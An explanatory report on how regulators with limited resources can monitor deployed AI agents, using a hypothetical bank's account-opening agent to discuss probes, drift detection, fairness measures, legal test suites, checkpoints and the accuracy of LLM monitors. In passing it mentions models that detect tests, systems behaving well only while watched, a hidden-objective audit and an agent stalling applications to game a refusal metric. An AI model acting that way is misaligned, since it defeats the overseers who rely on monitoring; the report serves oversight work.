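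To test the deployed agent, a regulator's programmers would have to connect Petri to the bank's application form, which Petri's software allows. They would then face two problems that do not arise in a laboratory. The auditor could not take back an application the bank had already processed, so each new approach would need a new application. The invented customers would also need entries in the identity register; otherwise the agent would be right to refuse them all. An outside monitor would need no more than a customer's access to the bank, but it would also need help from whoever runs the register.

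Writing good seeds takes knowledge of the country but little programming. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a tool called Bloom, which now works with Petri, can generate scenarios and judging criteria from a plain description of a behaviour. An examiner could describe the spelling problem in a sentence or two, but someone would first have to suspect it.

An outside monitor cannot see how the bank treated its real customers or count them, and it learns only the reasons stated in the refusal letter. It also misses any conduct that doesn't affect the reply. If the agent sent each customer's photograph to another company before opening the account, no probe would detect it.

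### How many probes are enough

Suppose a regulator sends 300 probes and the agent handles every one correctly. This limits how often the agent is likely to fail, though it does not prove that it never fails. If the failure rate is f, the chance that n independent probes all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 probes, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time or more.

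Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If n independent probes find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty such probes support an upper limit of 10%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. Establishing a low limit therefore takes many probes, and even a low failure rate can wrong many people. At 5,000 applications a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 50 failures daily.

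The rule holds only if the probes are a random sample of the cases the agent handles. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants have provincial spellings and the agent wrongly refuses half of them, so the true failure rate is 2.5%. If all 300 probes use spellings from the capital, every one may succeed, and the rule will give a limit of 1%, which is below the true rate. Sending 3,000 probes of the same kind would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

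The tests may not be independent either. An auditing agent that writes 300 variations on a single idea has in effect run far fewer than 300 tests. The judge must also recognise failures, because any failure it misses counts as a success under the rule.

Some models can detect when they are being tested, so probes also have to look like real use. In work on coding agents, Anthropic measured how realistic its tests were by showing an LLM judge one transcript from a test and one from real use, then counting how often the judge picked the test as the real one. The tests became more realistic when Petri's auditor had access to real instructions and tools. For the bank, the best probes would probably be copies of past applications with the personal details changed, but a regulator needs the bank's internal data to make them. Without that data, the regulator can still send 300 probes for each group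 it worries about and report a separate limit for each group.

### Checks on a schedule

A monitor can repeat a fixed set of checks, which takes less work than reading every trace. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, developed such a method for agents that office workers build without programmers. They started with the legal department of an aerospace company, where staff had built an agent for sensitive work and nobody could say who would notice if it stopped working properly. Such an agent can go wrong even if its builders change nothing, because a supplier updates the model, a document goes out of date or a permission expires.

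Their solution is a "readiness contract", a list of observable conditions that an agent must meet before anyone treats it as fit for use. Their example, for an agent that extracts information from technical documents, has five conditions. Adapted to the bank, they might be:

- The agent can reach the identity register and the credit bureau.
- Test queries return the right and current records.
- Each tool runs and returns the expected fields.
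- Every refusal letter contains a reason and the other required parts.
- A named employee is responsible for the agent, and staff know whom to alert if it fails.

Software runs these checks at set times and after any relevant change, such as a new model or a change to the register. Each run records whether the agent is ready, which condition failed, how strong the evidence is, how serious the failure is and what to do about it. A failure in a minor agent might be reported only to its owner. A failure in an agent that customers depend on should be reported to an administrator, and may lead to restrictions on the agent's use until someone has fixed the problem.

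More frequent checks catch problems sooner, but they cost more and create more false alarms. If the bank checks weekly and the agent starts refusing 20 honest customers a day just after a check, the agent could turn away 140 before the next one. Daily checks would reduce that to 20. Checking after every change helps only if the bank learns of the change, and a model's supplier may not announce one.

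The contract's most useful feature for a regulator is that it allows the answer "unknown". Levy and Berger's prototype separates confirmed findings, risks and things it cannot verify. If a bank refused to reveal its agent's settings, the prototype should list the evidence it still needed rather than assume there was no problem. If a monitor could only pass or fail the bank, the bank might benefit from keeping its settings secret.

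There is little evidence that the method works. Levy and Berger tried the prototype on six scenarios, including a missing document, an agent without an owner and a source whose age nobody could verify. It reached the expected conclusion each time, but they had written both the scenarios and the expected answers, and did not measure how many faults it would miss or false alarms it would raise. The prototype also cannot run on a schedule unless someone connects it to other software. Few researchers have studied how long a test result remains valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and classified 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about validity over time.

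A readiness contract also tests whether an agent is in working order, not whether its decisions are fair. The bank's agent could meet all five conditions and still refuse everyone with a provincial spelling. To catch that, somebody would have to add a sixth condition, for example that paired probes with the two spellings get the same result.

The monitor needs similar checks. Levy and Berger warn that an auditor built on a language model is vulnerable to the same updates and tool failures as the agents it examines. They suggest a fixed set of test cases as one safeguard. A regulator could keep a hundred old traces that its examiners already agree on, and run the judge on them whenever the judge's model changes. If the judge then gave application 48213 a 3 where it used to give a 9, a drop in alerts from the bank could come from the update rather than an improvement in the bank's agent.

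## Which assurance tasks can monitors perform, and which need people?

A monitor can help with almost any assurance task, but it can complete only those whose answers somebody could check against data. For most tasks, a person has to decide what the monitor's measurements mean. For example, a monitor can count how many people the bank's agent refused in one province, but a person has to decide whether the bank owes them compensation.

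The data a task needs depends on what an evaluator is examining. Procedural evaluations, which check an organisation's practices, rely mostly on documents. In Dias's scheme, substantive evaluations examine three layers: the AI system's technical components, the interaction between people and the system, and the system's effects on society. Traces and probes provide a lot of information about the components. For the other two layers, Dias lists methods largely from social science, such as interviews, diary studies and impact assessments. People have to do most of this work, though a monitor can contribute figures.

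| Task | Access it needs | What a monitor can deliver | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which AI systems are in use | Companies' declarations, purchasing records, network logs | A draft inventory and signs of undeclared systems | Compelling companies to declare their systems |
| Check that records exist and are complete | Traces and an independent count of cases | A list of missing records and fields | Finding out why they are missing and whether the rest are true |
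| Track performance and drift | Data from before and after release; correct answers for a sample | An alert that the data or the error rate has changed | Supplying correct answers; deciding how much decline is acceptable |
| Flag forbidden outputs or actions | Traces or probes, and written rules | Alerts that cite the evidence | Writing the rules and reviewing doubtful cases |
| Compare outcomes between groups | Decisions and each person's group | Differences in approval and error rates | Choosing a definition of fairness; judging the bank's explanation |
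| Detect and sort incidents | Traces, complaints, news reports | Groups of similar cases in order of apparent seriousness | Investigating causes; finding victims who never complained |
| Check claims about training | Training data and the developer's records | Evidence for or against a claim | Obtaining access; questioning the developer |
| Judge effects on society | Surveys, public statistics, data from many organisations | Trends and possible links | Establishing causes; deciding which effects matter |
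| Decide whether a breach is excusable | The case file and both sides' arguments | A summary of the facts and similar cases | The decision |
| Give redress | Contact details of those affected; legal power over the bank | A list of people affected and draft notices | Reversing decisions, paying compensation, hearing appeals |

Checking records is among the easiest of these tasks to automate. If a bank's ledger shows 5,000 decisions in a day and the monitor finds traces for only 4,930 of them, 70 traces are missing. Mirto and colleagues give the example of a loan agent that cannot reconstruct why it changed a credit recommendation after a model update. A monitor could help prevent this by checking that every trace includes the model version.

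Finding out which systems are in use is harder, because a monitor can search only where it has access. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST said that even employers may not know which AI services their staff use on personal devices.

Claims about training are even harder to check, since very different training can produce similar behaviour. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. A regulator whose banks rent foreign models would usually lack that access too.

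### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well the system works. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose detecting it with two comparisons. One compares data from before release with data from after it, and asks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The other compares performance. If M₀ is the system's accuracy before release, M₁ its accuracy since, and τ the largest acceptable fall, the monitor raises an alarm when there is good statistical evidence that

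M₀ − M₁ > τ

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in the data. At the bank, they might look like this:

- **Covariate shift:** The bank opens branches in the province, so more applicants have its spellings. The right decision for any given application stays the same.
- **Label shift:** Fraud becomes more common, but fraudulent applications look the same as before.
- **Concept drift:** The central bank starts accepting a second document where surnames differ, so an application that the agent should once have refused now deserves approval.

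Software can look for covariate shift every day because it needs only the applications. Credit scorers often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into categories and compares their shares:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is category i's share of cases in the reference period and aᵢ is its share now. A common threshold for an alarm is 0.2. If the province's share of applicants rose from 8% to 25%, and all other applicants formed a single category, the index would be 0.23 and the monitor would raise an alarm. But if the share of applications refused doubled from 2% to 4%, the index would be only 0.014. At 5,000 applications a day, the bank would be refusing another 100 people daily and the monitor would not raise an alarm. A daily count of refusals would detect this increase better.

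The index also works badly with small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing had changed. With 50 people in each daily batch, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 people it raised one on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. A rural lender with 50 applicants a day would therefore do better to compare a week's applications at a time. Another standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than one day of false alarms at every batch size and detected large changes on up to 90% of the days they were present. One of the other methods also raised few false alarms, but it missed nearly every real change. Singh used a single dataset and changed only one variable, people's ages, so these results show the risk of using small samples but are not enough to rank the methods.

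The choice of reference period also affects how often a monitor raises alarms when nothing is wrong. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, a detector raised alarms on 29 of 45 batches of data without faults, but on none of the 15 where demand matched the reference period. The detector had correctly identified a change in conditions. A regulator in a farming country might get similar alarms every harvest if its reference data came from the dry season.

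Harmful and harmless changes are difficult to tell apart without correct answers to compare with the system's decisions. Dolin and colleagues note that such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose using disagreement between predictive models as a warning sign instead. They report few false alarms for harmless changes in tests that included hospital patient data. Both papers concern predictive models, so their methods would be better suited to monitoring the bank's approval rates than to checking the wording of its refusal letters.

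An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the agent's error rate is 2% everywhere and then rises to 20% in the province, which has 8% of applicants. The overall rate rises only to about 3.4%, which would not trigger an alarm set at a two-point fall in accuracy. To detect the change, the monitor would have to check the province separately. Even that would not reveal any drift if the agent had treated the province's spellings as fraud since its first day, because the error rate would never have changed.

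People still have to decide what to do after an alarm. Mirto and colleagues observe that monitoring can show a change without determining when an earlier approval has stopped being valid. A regulator could set a rule for this in advance, for example by requiring a new test whenever the province's error rate passes 4%.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Suppose the same bank also uses an agent to decide on small loans. It receives 100 applications from the capital and 100 from the province:

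| | Capital | Province |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants approved | 45 | 30 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 36 | 24 |

Whether the agent treats the two groups equally depends on the definition of fairness:

- **Equal approval rates:** The agent approves 45% of applicants from the capital and 30% from the province, so it fails.
- **Equal chances for people who would repay:** It approves 36 of 60 such applicants from the capital and 24 of 40 from the province. Both are 60%, so it passes.
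- **Equal repayment among approved applicants:** In the capital 36 of 45 repay, and in the province 24 of 30. Both are 80%, so it passes.

The agent cannot pass all three while the groups' repayment rates differ. If it approved n people in each group and gave everyone who would repay the same chance t of approval, the share of loans repaid would be 60t/n in the capital and 40t/n in the province, so the capital's share would always be one and a half times the province's.

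Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to use. A regulator who thinks the province repays less because banks have long offered it worse terms might insist on equal approval rates. One who cares most about reliable individual borrowers might prefer equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Dias suggests that bias audits of loans might try to maximise true positives, while those in health care might try to minimise false negatives. For a fixed group of people who would repay, these goals are the same, since each additional person approved is one fewer wrongly refused. The more important choice is how many bad loans a lender should accept to refuse fewer good borrowers.

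The monitor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Without the two columns separating the groups, it would see only 75 approvals from 200 applications, with 80% of the loans repaid. The bank's records probably include addresses, but they may not include language, religion or caste. Dias notes that the original American version of a bias test researchers adapted for India omits caste, so using that version in India would miss one of the country's main forms of discrimination. A monitor could guess people's groups from their surnames, but it might make the same spelling mistakes as the agent.

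Some of the figures in the example would not be available in practice. The bank learns whether its 75 borrowers repay, but not whether the 125 people it refused would have repaid. The monitor could therefore calculate approval rates and repayment among borrowers, but not the chance that someone who would repay is approved. To estimate that, the bank would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, or a credit bureau would have to find out how the refused applicants repaid other lenders.

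Fairness is easier to assess when the bank is only opening accounts. There is no obvious reason to expect people in the province to be less honest about their identities than people in the capital. If both groups are equally honest, the definitions of fairness no longer conflict, and a large gap in their refusal rates is much stronger evidence that the agent is at fault.

### Judging whether a refusal was lawful

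Suppose the woman the agent refused over two letters of her surname complains, and both she and the bank accept the trace as accurate. The bank says the police had warned it about criminals who altered surnames, and that the law requires it to refuse suspicious customers. She replies that the agent could have asked for another document.

More monitoring would not resolve this dispute, because the two sides already agree on what happened. They disagree about how much weight the warning deserved, how much trouble a second check would have been, and which of the bank's duties should take priority. When the law is unclear, a court's ruling partly decides what the law requires, for this bank and for others, whereas a measurement only estimates something that was already true.

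Fair procedure normally requires courts and regulators to hear both sides, give reasons and allow an appeal. A decision made without these steps could be invalid even if its conclusion was right.

A language model might learn to predict court rulings, which would help an examiner decide which complaints to read first. But a prediction gives the customer no enforceable right, and it would reproduce any mistakes in past rulings. In a country whose courts have never considered a refusal by an AI agent, the model would also have few relevant cases to learn from.

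Deciding whether a breach is excusable requires further judgement. The bank might ask for leniency because it found the fault itself and corrected it within a week. A monitor could confirm the dates, but the regulator would have to decide how much they matter. Once the regulator had ruled in the woman's favour, the monitor could find similar refusals, so that the bank could reopen those applications without waiting for each customer to complain.

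### What NIST lists as unsolved

Rao and colleagues found that people who monitor whether a system works mostly have questions about how to measure it. Those who monitor compliance with rules are less sure what to look for. This matches the difference between drift, where the main difficulties are technical, and lawfulness, where someone first has to decide what the rule requires. NIST's six kinds of monitoring each have unsolved problems:

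- **Functioning:** Evaluators lack agreed baselines, thresholds and reliable sets of correct answers, and they struggle to detect drift and track it over long periods.
- **Technical operation:** Logs are scattered across many computers and companies, and some costs, such as human labour, are hard to trace to a system.
- **Human users:** Little is known about who uses a system, what they intend or how it changes their behaviour.
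- **Security:** It is hard to detect a system that behaves well only while it is being monitored.
- **Compliance:** Many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service, and laws change and differ between countries.
- **Large-scale effects:** There are no settled measures of benefit to people, incident reports can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of them, and nobody can fully follow what happens to models that anyone can download.

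There is also no agreement on who should do the monitoring, who should fix the problems it finds, how often it should happen, or how it differs from an audit. Participants warned against choosing measures because the data is convenient, and about measures that stop working once they become targets. For example, if the regulator judged the bank by its refusals, the bank's agent could leave difficult applications pending forever instead of refusing them.

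The workshops are weak evidence about the needs of regulators in poorer countries because the participants were US federal agencies and outside experts from companies, universities and civil society. Regulators in poorer countries would face the same technical problems with fewer people to solve them.

### Starting with organisational practices

Dias suggests making organisational practices and professional expertise the baseline safeguards in countries where testing AI systems is difficult. She calls assurance of organisations "low-hanging fruit". A regulator could ask the bank who is responsible for the agent, what risks it assessed before release and how customers can appeal. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, offers a starting point for such questions. A simple monitor could then check whether the bank has documents covering these points, whether it has updated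 them since it last changed models and whether the responsible person still works there.

This approach needs little computing power and no access to the model. However, a bank can have excellent paperwork and still refuse honest customers. An expert also has to judge whether a risk assessment is any good, and Dias reports that prospective users of ISO/IEC 42001 in developing countries do not yet fully understand it.

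The most useful procedural requirements would produce evidence about the system itself. For example, a regulator could require the bank to report its refusals by province every month and to have a clerk review 50 of them. The regulator would only need to check that the bank did both, but the results could reveal the spelling problem.

### Limiting agents instead of watching them

One objection to monitoring is that it would be safer to restrict what agents can do. NIST noted in the Federal Register (2026) that some organisations already apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, and zero-trust design, which requires checks even on requests from inside the organisation's network. At the bank, a similar rule might let the agent approve applications but allow only a clerk to refuse them.

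Limits have a clear advantage over monitoring because they act before harm occurs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. They agree that limits matter, but argue that setting them requires people to predict failures, and that monitoring is meant for failures no one predicted.

That reply is right about harms nobody foresaw, but a broad limit can do more than it suggests. The bank could require a clerk's approval for every refusal without foreseeing the spelling problem, as long as it recognised that wrongful refusals are possible. Monitors that rely on simple rules also depend on foresight.

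A small regulator may also find a limit easier to check than a pattern of decisions. The regulator could send the bank a few applications that deserve refusal and see whether the agent passes them to a clerk. But at a refusal rate of 2%, the limit would require the bank's clerks to review 100 applications a day. They might start accepting the agent's recommendations without reading them, and the limit would do nothing about wrongful approvals. A monitor could detect both problems, for instance by measuring how often clerks disagree with the agent and how long they spend on each case.

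## Can a monitor check a system against a country's own law?

A monitor can check a system against a country's law only after someone has turned that law into tests, and it is easy to misstate the law in doing so. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) wrote 125 requirements for testing AI agents in the United States and Vietnam. When they audited the list, they found that 24 requirements misstated the rule in force.

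### From a statute to a verdict

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Suppose a bank there uses an agent to process deposits and file these reports. Anyone who wants to test the agent has to take five steps, and each can go wrong:

| Step | For the cash report | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Find the regulation on reporting cash | The text is out of date or not binding |
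| Obligation | The bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 | The tester misreads who must report, or overlooks an exemption |
| Testable item | The agent files a report whenever a cash deposit exceeds $10,000 | The item has the wrong figure, or describes something nobody can observe |
| Scenario | A customer deposits $12,000 in cash | A faulty agent would behave just like a correct one |
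| Verdict | A judge decides whether the agent filed the report | The judge accepts a mention of the rule as compliance |

The test scenario must be chosen carefully. One of the faults that Luong and Sanyal planted in their agents was a reporting threshold of $15,000 instead of $10,000. A deposit of $20,000 would not expose this fault because both the faulty agent and a correct one would file a report, and a deposit of $9,000 would not because neither would file. Only a deposit above $10,000 and no higher than $15,000 would expose it.

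A tester at a real bank would not know which wrong figure to look for, but could still check the agent's threshold with two deposits. The threshold is too high if the agent files no report at $10,001, and too low if it files one at exactly $10,000. The tester should repeat both deposits, since an agent built on a language model may not apply the same threshold every time.

A monitor that reads traces doesn't need invented scenarios, because its cases come from real customers. It may not need an LLM judge either. If the trace records the amount of each deposit and whether the agent filed a report, a short script can find every deposit above $10,000 that the agent didn't report. The script would still be wrong if its author had misread the law.

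Many legal duties set no number that a script could check a system against. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines, including some from the European Union, American states, China, Japan and South Korea. It finds that they set out the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry one out. A tester who turns such a duty into a checklist has to make up some of the items.

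Sometimes the rule a monitor needs is not in the statute but in another document. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law requires a conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems before deployment but, according to Luong and Sanyal, leaves the list of those systems to the Prime Minister. A monitor with only the statute could not determine whether a bank's account-opening agent needed an assessment.

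### Testing agents against American and Vietnamese rules

Luong and Sanyal wanted to know whether a set of tests would expose an agent that broke specific rules. They divided their 125 requirements equally among five groups: American financial technology, insurance and health care, and Vietnamese banking and insurance. They also wrote five faults for each group. They then had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B) each write 60 test suites of 30 scenarios, for a total of 180 suites and 5,400 scenarios.

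To run a suite, they put all five of the group's faults into the instructions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether the agent's responses exposed each fault. These tests resemble the probes an outside monitor would send, but involved no real bank, customers or traces.

The audit of the requirements may matter more to a regulator than the test results. Besides the 24 requirements that misstated the rule, 46 cited a source that was incorrect or no longer current. A further 31 relied only on sources that were not binding or that the auditors could not identify or verify. The remaining 24 had none of these problems. Seven of the 25 planted faults also misstated their rule.

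Even the 24 clean items are uncertain. AI agents carried out the audit, and Luong reviewed only the 30 items they had initially flagged as misstating a rule. Nobody checked the clean ones by hand, and no lawyer reviewed the audit. Local lawyers would presumably have made fewer mistakes in the list, but they would still have had to keep it current, since several of the sources had changed before the tests ran.

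Luong and Sanyal measured detection in two ways. First, the judge read each scenario and predicted whether it should expose the fault. Then they ran the scenario against the faulty agent. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of a suite's 30 scenarios exposed the fault, with the range across the three models that wrote the suites.

| Planted fault | Predicted from reading the suite | Found by running it |
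|---|---|---|
| A required rule is absent | 78–87% | 95–98% |
| Wrong threshold | 32–75% | 57–72% |
| Wrong calculation or measure | 18–22% | 38–43% |
| Agent exceeds its role | 17–45% | 18–35% |
| Weakness that an attacker could exploit | 30–70% | 17–28% |

Missing rules were easy to find because almost any scenario on the right topic exposed them. If a bank's agent never gave reasons for a refusal, the first refusal letter would reveal it. Weaknesses to attack were much harder to find. The suites included scenarios aimed at them, but these rarely triggered the weakness. A clean result is therefore much better evidence that no procedure is missing than that a clever fraudster couldn't talk the agent out of checking an identity card.

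These percentages describe batches of 30 scenarios, and a single scenario is far less likely to expose a problem. Luong and Sanyal later retested the American insurance group with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both agent and judge. Claude and a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed that 7,617 of the 7,816 runs exposed nothing.

Reading a test plan was also a poor way to predict what it would catch. In the original runs, the predictions were wrong for about a third of the fault-suite pairs. In the retest, predictions matched results 53.6% of the time, slightly less than the 54.9% expected by chance. Randomness in the agent explains little of this, because two runs of the same tests agreed 91.7% of the time. A regulator who approved a bank's tests after only reading the plan could therefore be badly wrong about what they would catch, at least if the tests resembled these.

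The suites also left large gaps. On average, a suite covered about a third of its group's requirements, and 22 of the 125 requirements were in no suite. The gaps included consumer-protection disclosures, such as the notice an American lender sends when it refuses credit. A regulator that simply asked a language model to write tests for a bank could end up with none for that notice.

### How well the judge agreed with an expert

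To check the judge, Luong and Sanyal asked a financial expert with at least ten years' experience to assess 50 of its predictions without seeing its verdicts. The judge's verdict was yes for 25 and no for 25. The expert agreed with the judge on 43 of the 50, or 86%.

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The expert said yes to 18 cases and no to 32, so by chance both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.36 = 18% of cases and no in 0.5 × 0.64 = 32%. The expected agreement is therefore 50%, and κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. The same expert agreed with the judge on 35 of 40 individual runs from the retest, which gives a κ of 0.75.

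Both values are fairly good, though with so few cases the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The direction of the errors matters more. In all 12 disagreements, the judge marked a fault as exposed and the expert did not, so the detection rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. For the predictions, the disagreement usually arose because the scenario touched on the right topic but didn't force a faulty agent to act differently from a correct one.

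Luong and Sanyal relied on one expert, so their study cannot show how often experts would disagree. They tested one faulty agent in single exchanges, with five faults active at once, so the results may not apply to an agent that works through several steps. They did not run a fault-free agent for comparison, so some apparent detections may be ordinary mistakes by the model. The judge may have favoured one of the three models that wrote the suites, because both came from the same developer. Claude models also helped to draft some of the requirements and faults.

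None of these figures measures legal compliance. A detection rate of 63% for wrong thresholds does not mean that an agent obeyed 63% of the law, or that a monitor would catch 63% of real breaches. Where the requirement misstated the law, the tests could at best find departures from a rule that does not exist. For the same reason, it would be unwise to take comfort from the higher detection rates when run in the Vietnamese groups, which were 56% and 58%, against 34% for American financial technology.

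### Whether the model uses the rule

Language models have done better at assessing compliance from documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on one law, the European Union's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, including credit scorers, with about two thirds meant to break one of five articles of the Act. Three members of a legally trained team of six students, graduates and lawyers rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for probable compliance.

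The models' agreement with the median human rating ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 on a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of that rating on all but 7 excerpts. Some models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the people did and only 2% as less compliant. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias towards generous ratings shrank but its other scores got worse.

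The human raters did not always agree either. They rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5, so if a model matched the middle rating, its rating would match one side of a legal dispute. The excerpts may also be easier to assess than real documents, because a model wrote them with instructions on what to breach.

A model can also reach a correct verdict while ignoring the rule it was given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and cases from 20 sets of rules. The sets included an American state law on AI safety and online platforms' own policies, so the averages do not describe any one legal system. The study kept each case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different field, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not".

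Altering the rule seldom changed the models' verdicts. On average across the five models, deleting the rule changed 5% of verdicts, reversing it changed 7% and replacing it changed 8%. The four general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time with the correct rule, and almost as often with no rule. The fifth, the safety model Llama Guard, was right 51% of the time because it called nearly everything compliant.

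Many of the cases were probably so clear that a model could guess the answer without the rule. For each general-purpose model, deleting the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 94 to 187 of more than 3,000 cases. The models were also openly available, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may follow a rule more closely.

Still, the result is worrying for a country whose law differs from the rules most common in models' training data. Suppose the country requires banks to report cash deposits above the equivalent of $5,000. A judge that learned the American threshold of $10,000 in training might pass an unreported deposit of $7,000 even when given the local rule. A regulator could test for this by giving the judge the same trace twice, once with each threshold. If the verdict stayed the same, the judge would not be applying the rule it was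 given.

### India's techno-legal approach

Governments have also begun to consider building rules into AI systems, so that software enforces the rules while the system runs. India calls its version "techno-legal". The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a committee appointed by the technology ministry, describe techno-legal tools as verifiable ways to carry out established policy. Their examples are content authentication, privacy protection and bias reduction.

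Some of these requirements would be much easier than others to program as checks. A program could check whether a picture carries a mark showing that AI made it, but somebody would have to choose a definition of fairness before a program could check for bias.

In January 2026, the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser extended the idea in a white paper. It covers five stages, from data collection to "trusted agents" (Werner, 2026, *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*). It builds on existing laws, such as the data protection act of 2023, rather than proposing a separate AI law. AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* lists standardised automated checks, audit trails and low-cost compliance through public digital infrastructure among the white paper's foundations. The white paper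 also distinguishes people who use an AI system from people affected by it, and calls for specific protection for those affected by automated decisions in welfare schemes, who are in much the same position as the bank's refused customers.

The approach is mostly voluntary for now. The guidelines advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", though some basic measures may later become mandatory. They acknowledge limits on regulatory capacity and call for a new AI Safety Institute to supply expertise, while sector regulators keep their enforcement powers. So the Reserve Bank of India would still have to decide what a bank's duties mean for its agent before anyone could write a monitoring test for them.

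### Singapore's checkpoints

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more specific design, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with banks and financial technology companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. No action should go ahead unless somebody has declared and authorised it and the checkpoint has assessed it. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework covers when to call for human review, and gives payments, trading orders and credit approvals as examples of actions such agents might take.

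This combines a limit with a monitor, since the checkpoint can stop an action and also leaves a record for later review. However, it covers only the end of the chain from statute to verdict, and the bank is responsible for the beginning. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the checkpoints keep agents within mandates, policies and risk boundaries that the institutions set themselves. If the bank wrote down the threshold as $15,000 instead of $10,000, the checkpoint would record each unreported deposit of $12,000 as properly authorised.

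The cash rule is also hard to enforce with a checkpoint, because an agent that fails to file a report has proposed no action to stop. The bank would have to link the report to the deposit, for example by blocking any cash deposit above $10,000 until the agent has prepared it.

Human review could also be expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times), Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. He argues for reserving human judgement for decisions such as rejected loans, suspected fraud and large transfers to new counterparties.

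SAFR has no more legal force than India's white paper. Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A small regulator elsewhere could still borrow one part of it by asking a bank for the rules behind its checkpoints and comparing them with the law, provided the law already lets the regulator inspect the bank's controls. An examiner with no training in machine learning could spot a $15,000 threshold in a list of those rules much faster than in a year of traces.

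Both the bank's checkpoints and the regulator's monitor would need updating whenever the law changed. If the central bank lowered the reporting threshold to $8,000 from 1 July, a monitor with the old figure would miss an unreported deposit of $9,000 on 2 July. A monitor with only the new figure would wrongly flag an unreported $9,000 deposit made in June. Each rule in a monitor therefore needs a source, a start date and an end date, and somebody at the regulator has to be responsible for keeping these details correct.

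## How accurate are AI monitors?

A monitor with a correct, up-to-date rule can still misapply it. In two recent studies, LLM judges assessing agents' traces agreed with people roughly as closely as people agreed with each other. In tests by OpenAI, monitors caught every case of some types of planted violation and almost none of others. Even a monitor that does well on such tests can send a regulator mostly false alerts if real violations are rare.

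### Why most alerts can be wrong

In this illustrative example, a monitor checks 1,000,000 interactions a month, of which 1,000 are violations. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 900 of them. Its false-positive rate is only 1%, but it still wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 interactions. The monitor therefore raises 10,890 alerts, of which about 8% are actual violations. Reviewing all the alerts at 10 minutes each takes 1,815 hours a month, which requires about 15 reviewers working 120 hours each.

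Now suppose a second check looks at every alert, keeps 90% of the true ones and removes 95% of the false ones:

| | First check only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 900 | 810 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | 8% | 62% |
| Violations missed | 100 | 190 |
| Review time | 1,815 hours | 218 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 15 | 2 |

With the second check, the monitor misses 90 more violations, but a small office would still find far more than it would without the check. Two reviewers can read 1,440 alerts a month, which would include only about 119 violations without the second check. With it, they could read every alert and find all 810 violations among them.

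Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the million contained only 100 violations, the first check's precision would fall below 1%, and the second check would raise it to only about 14%.

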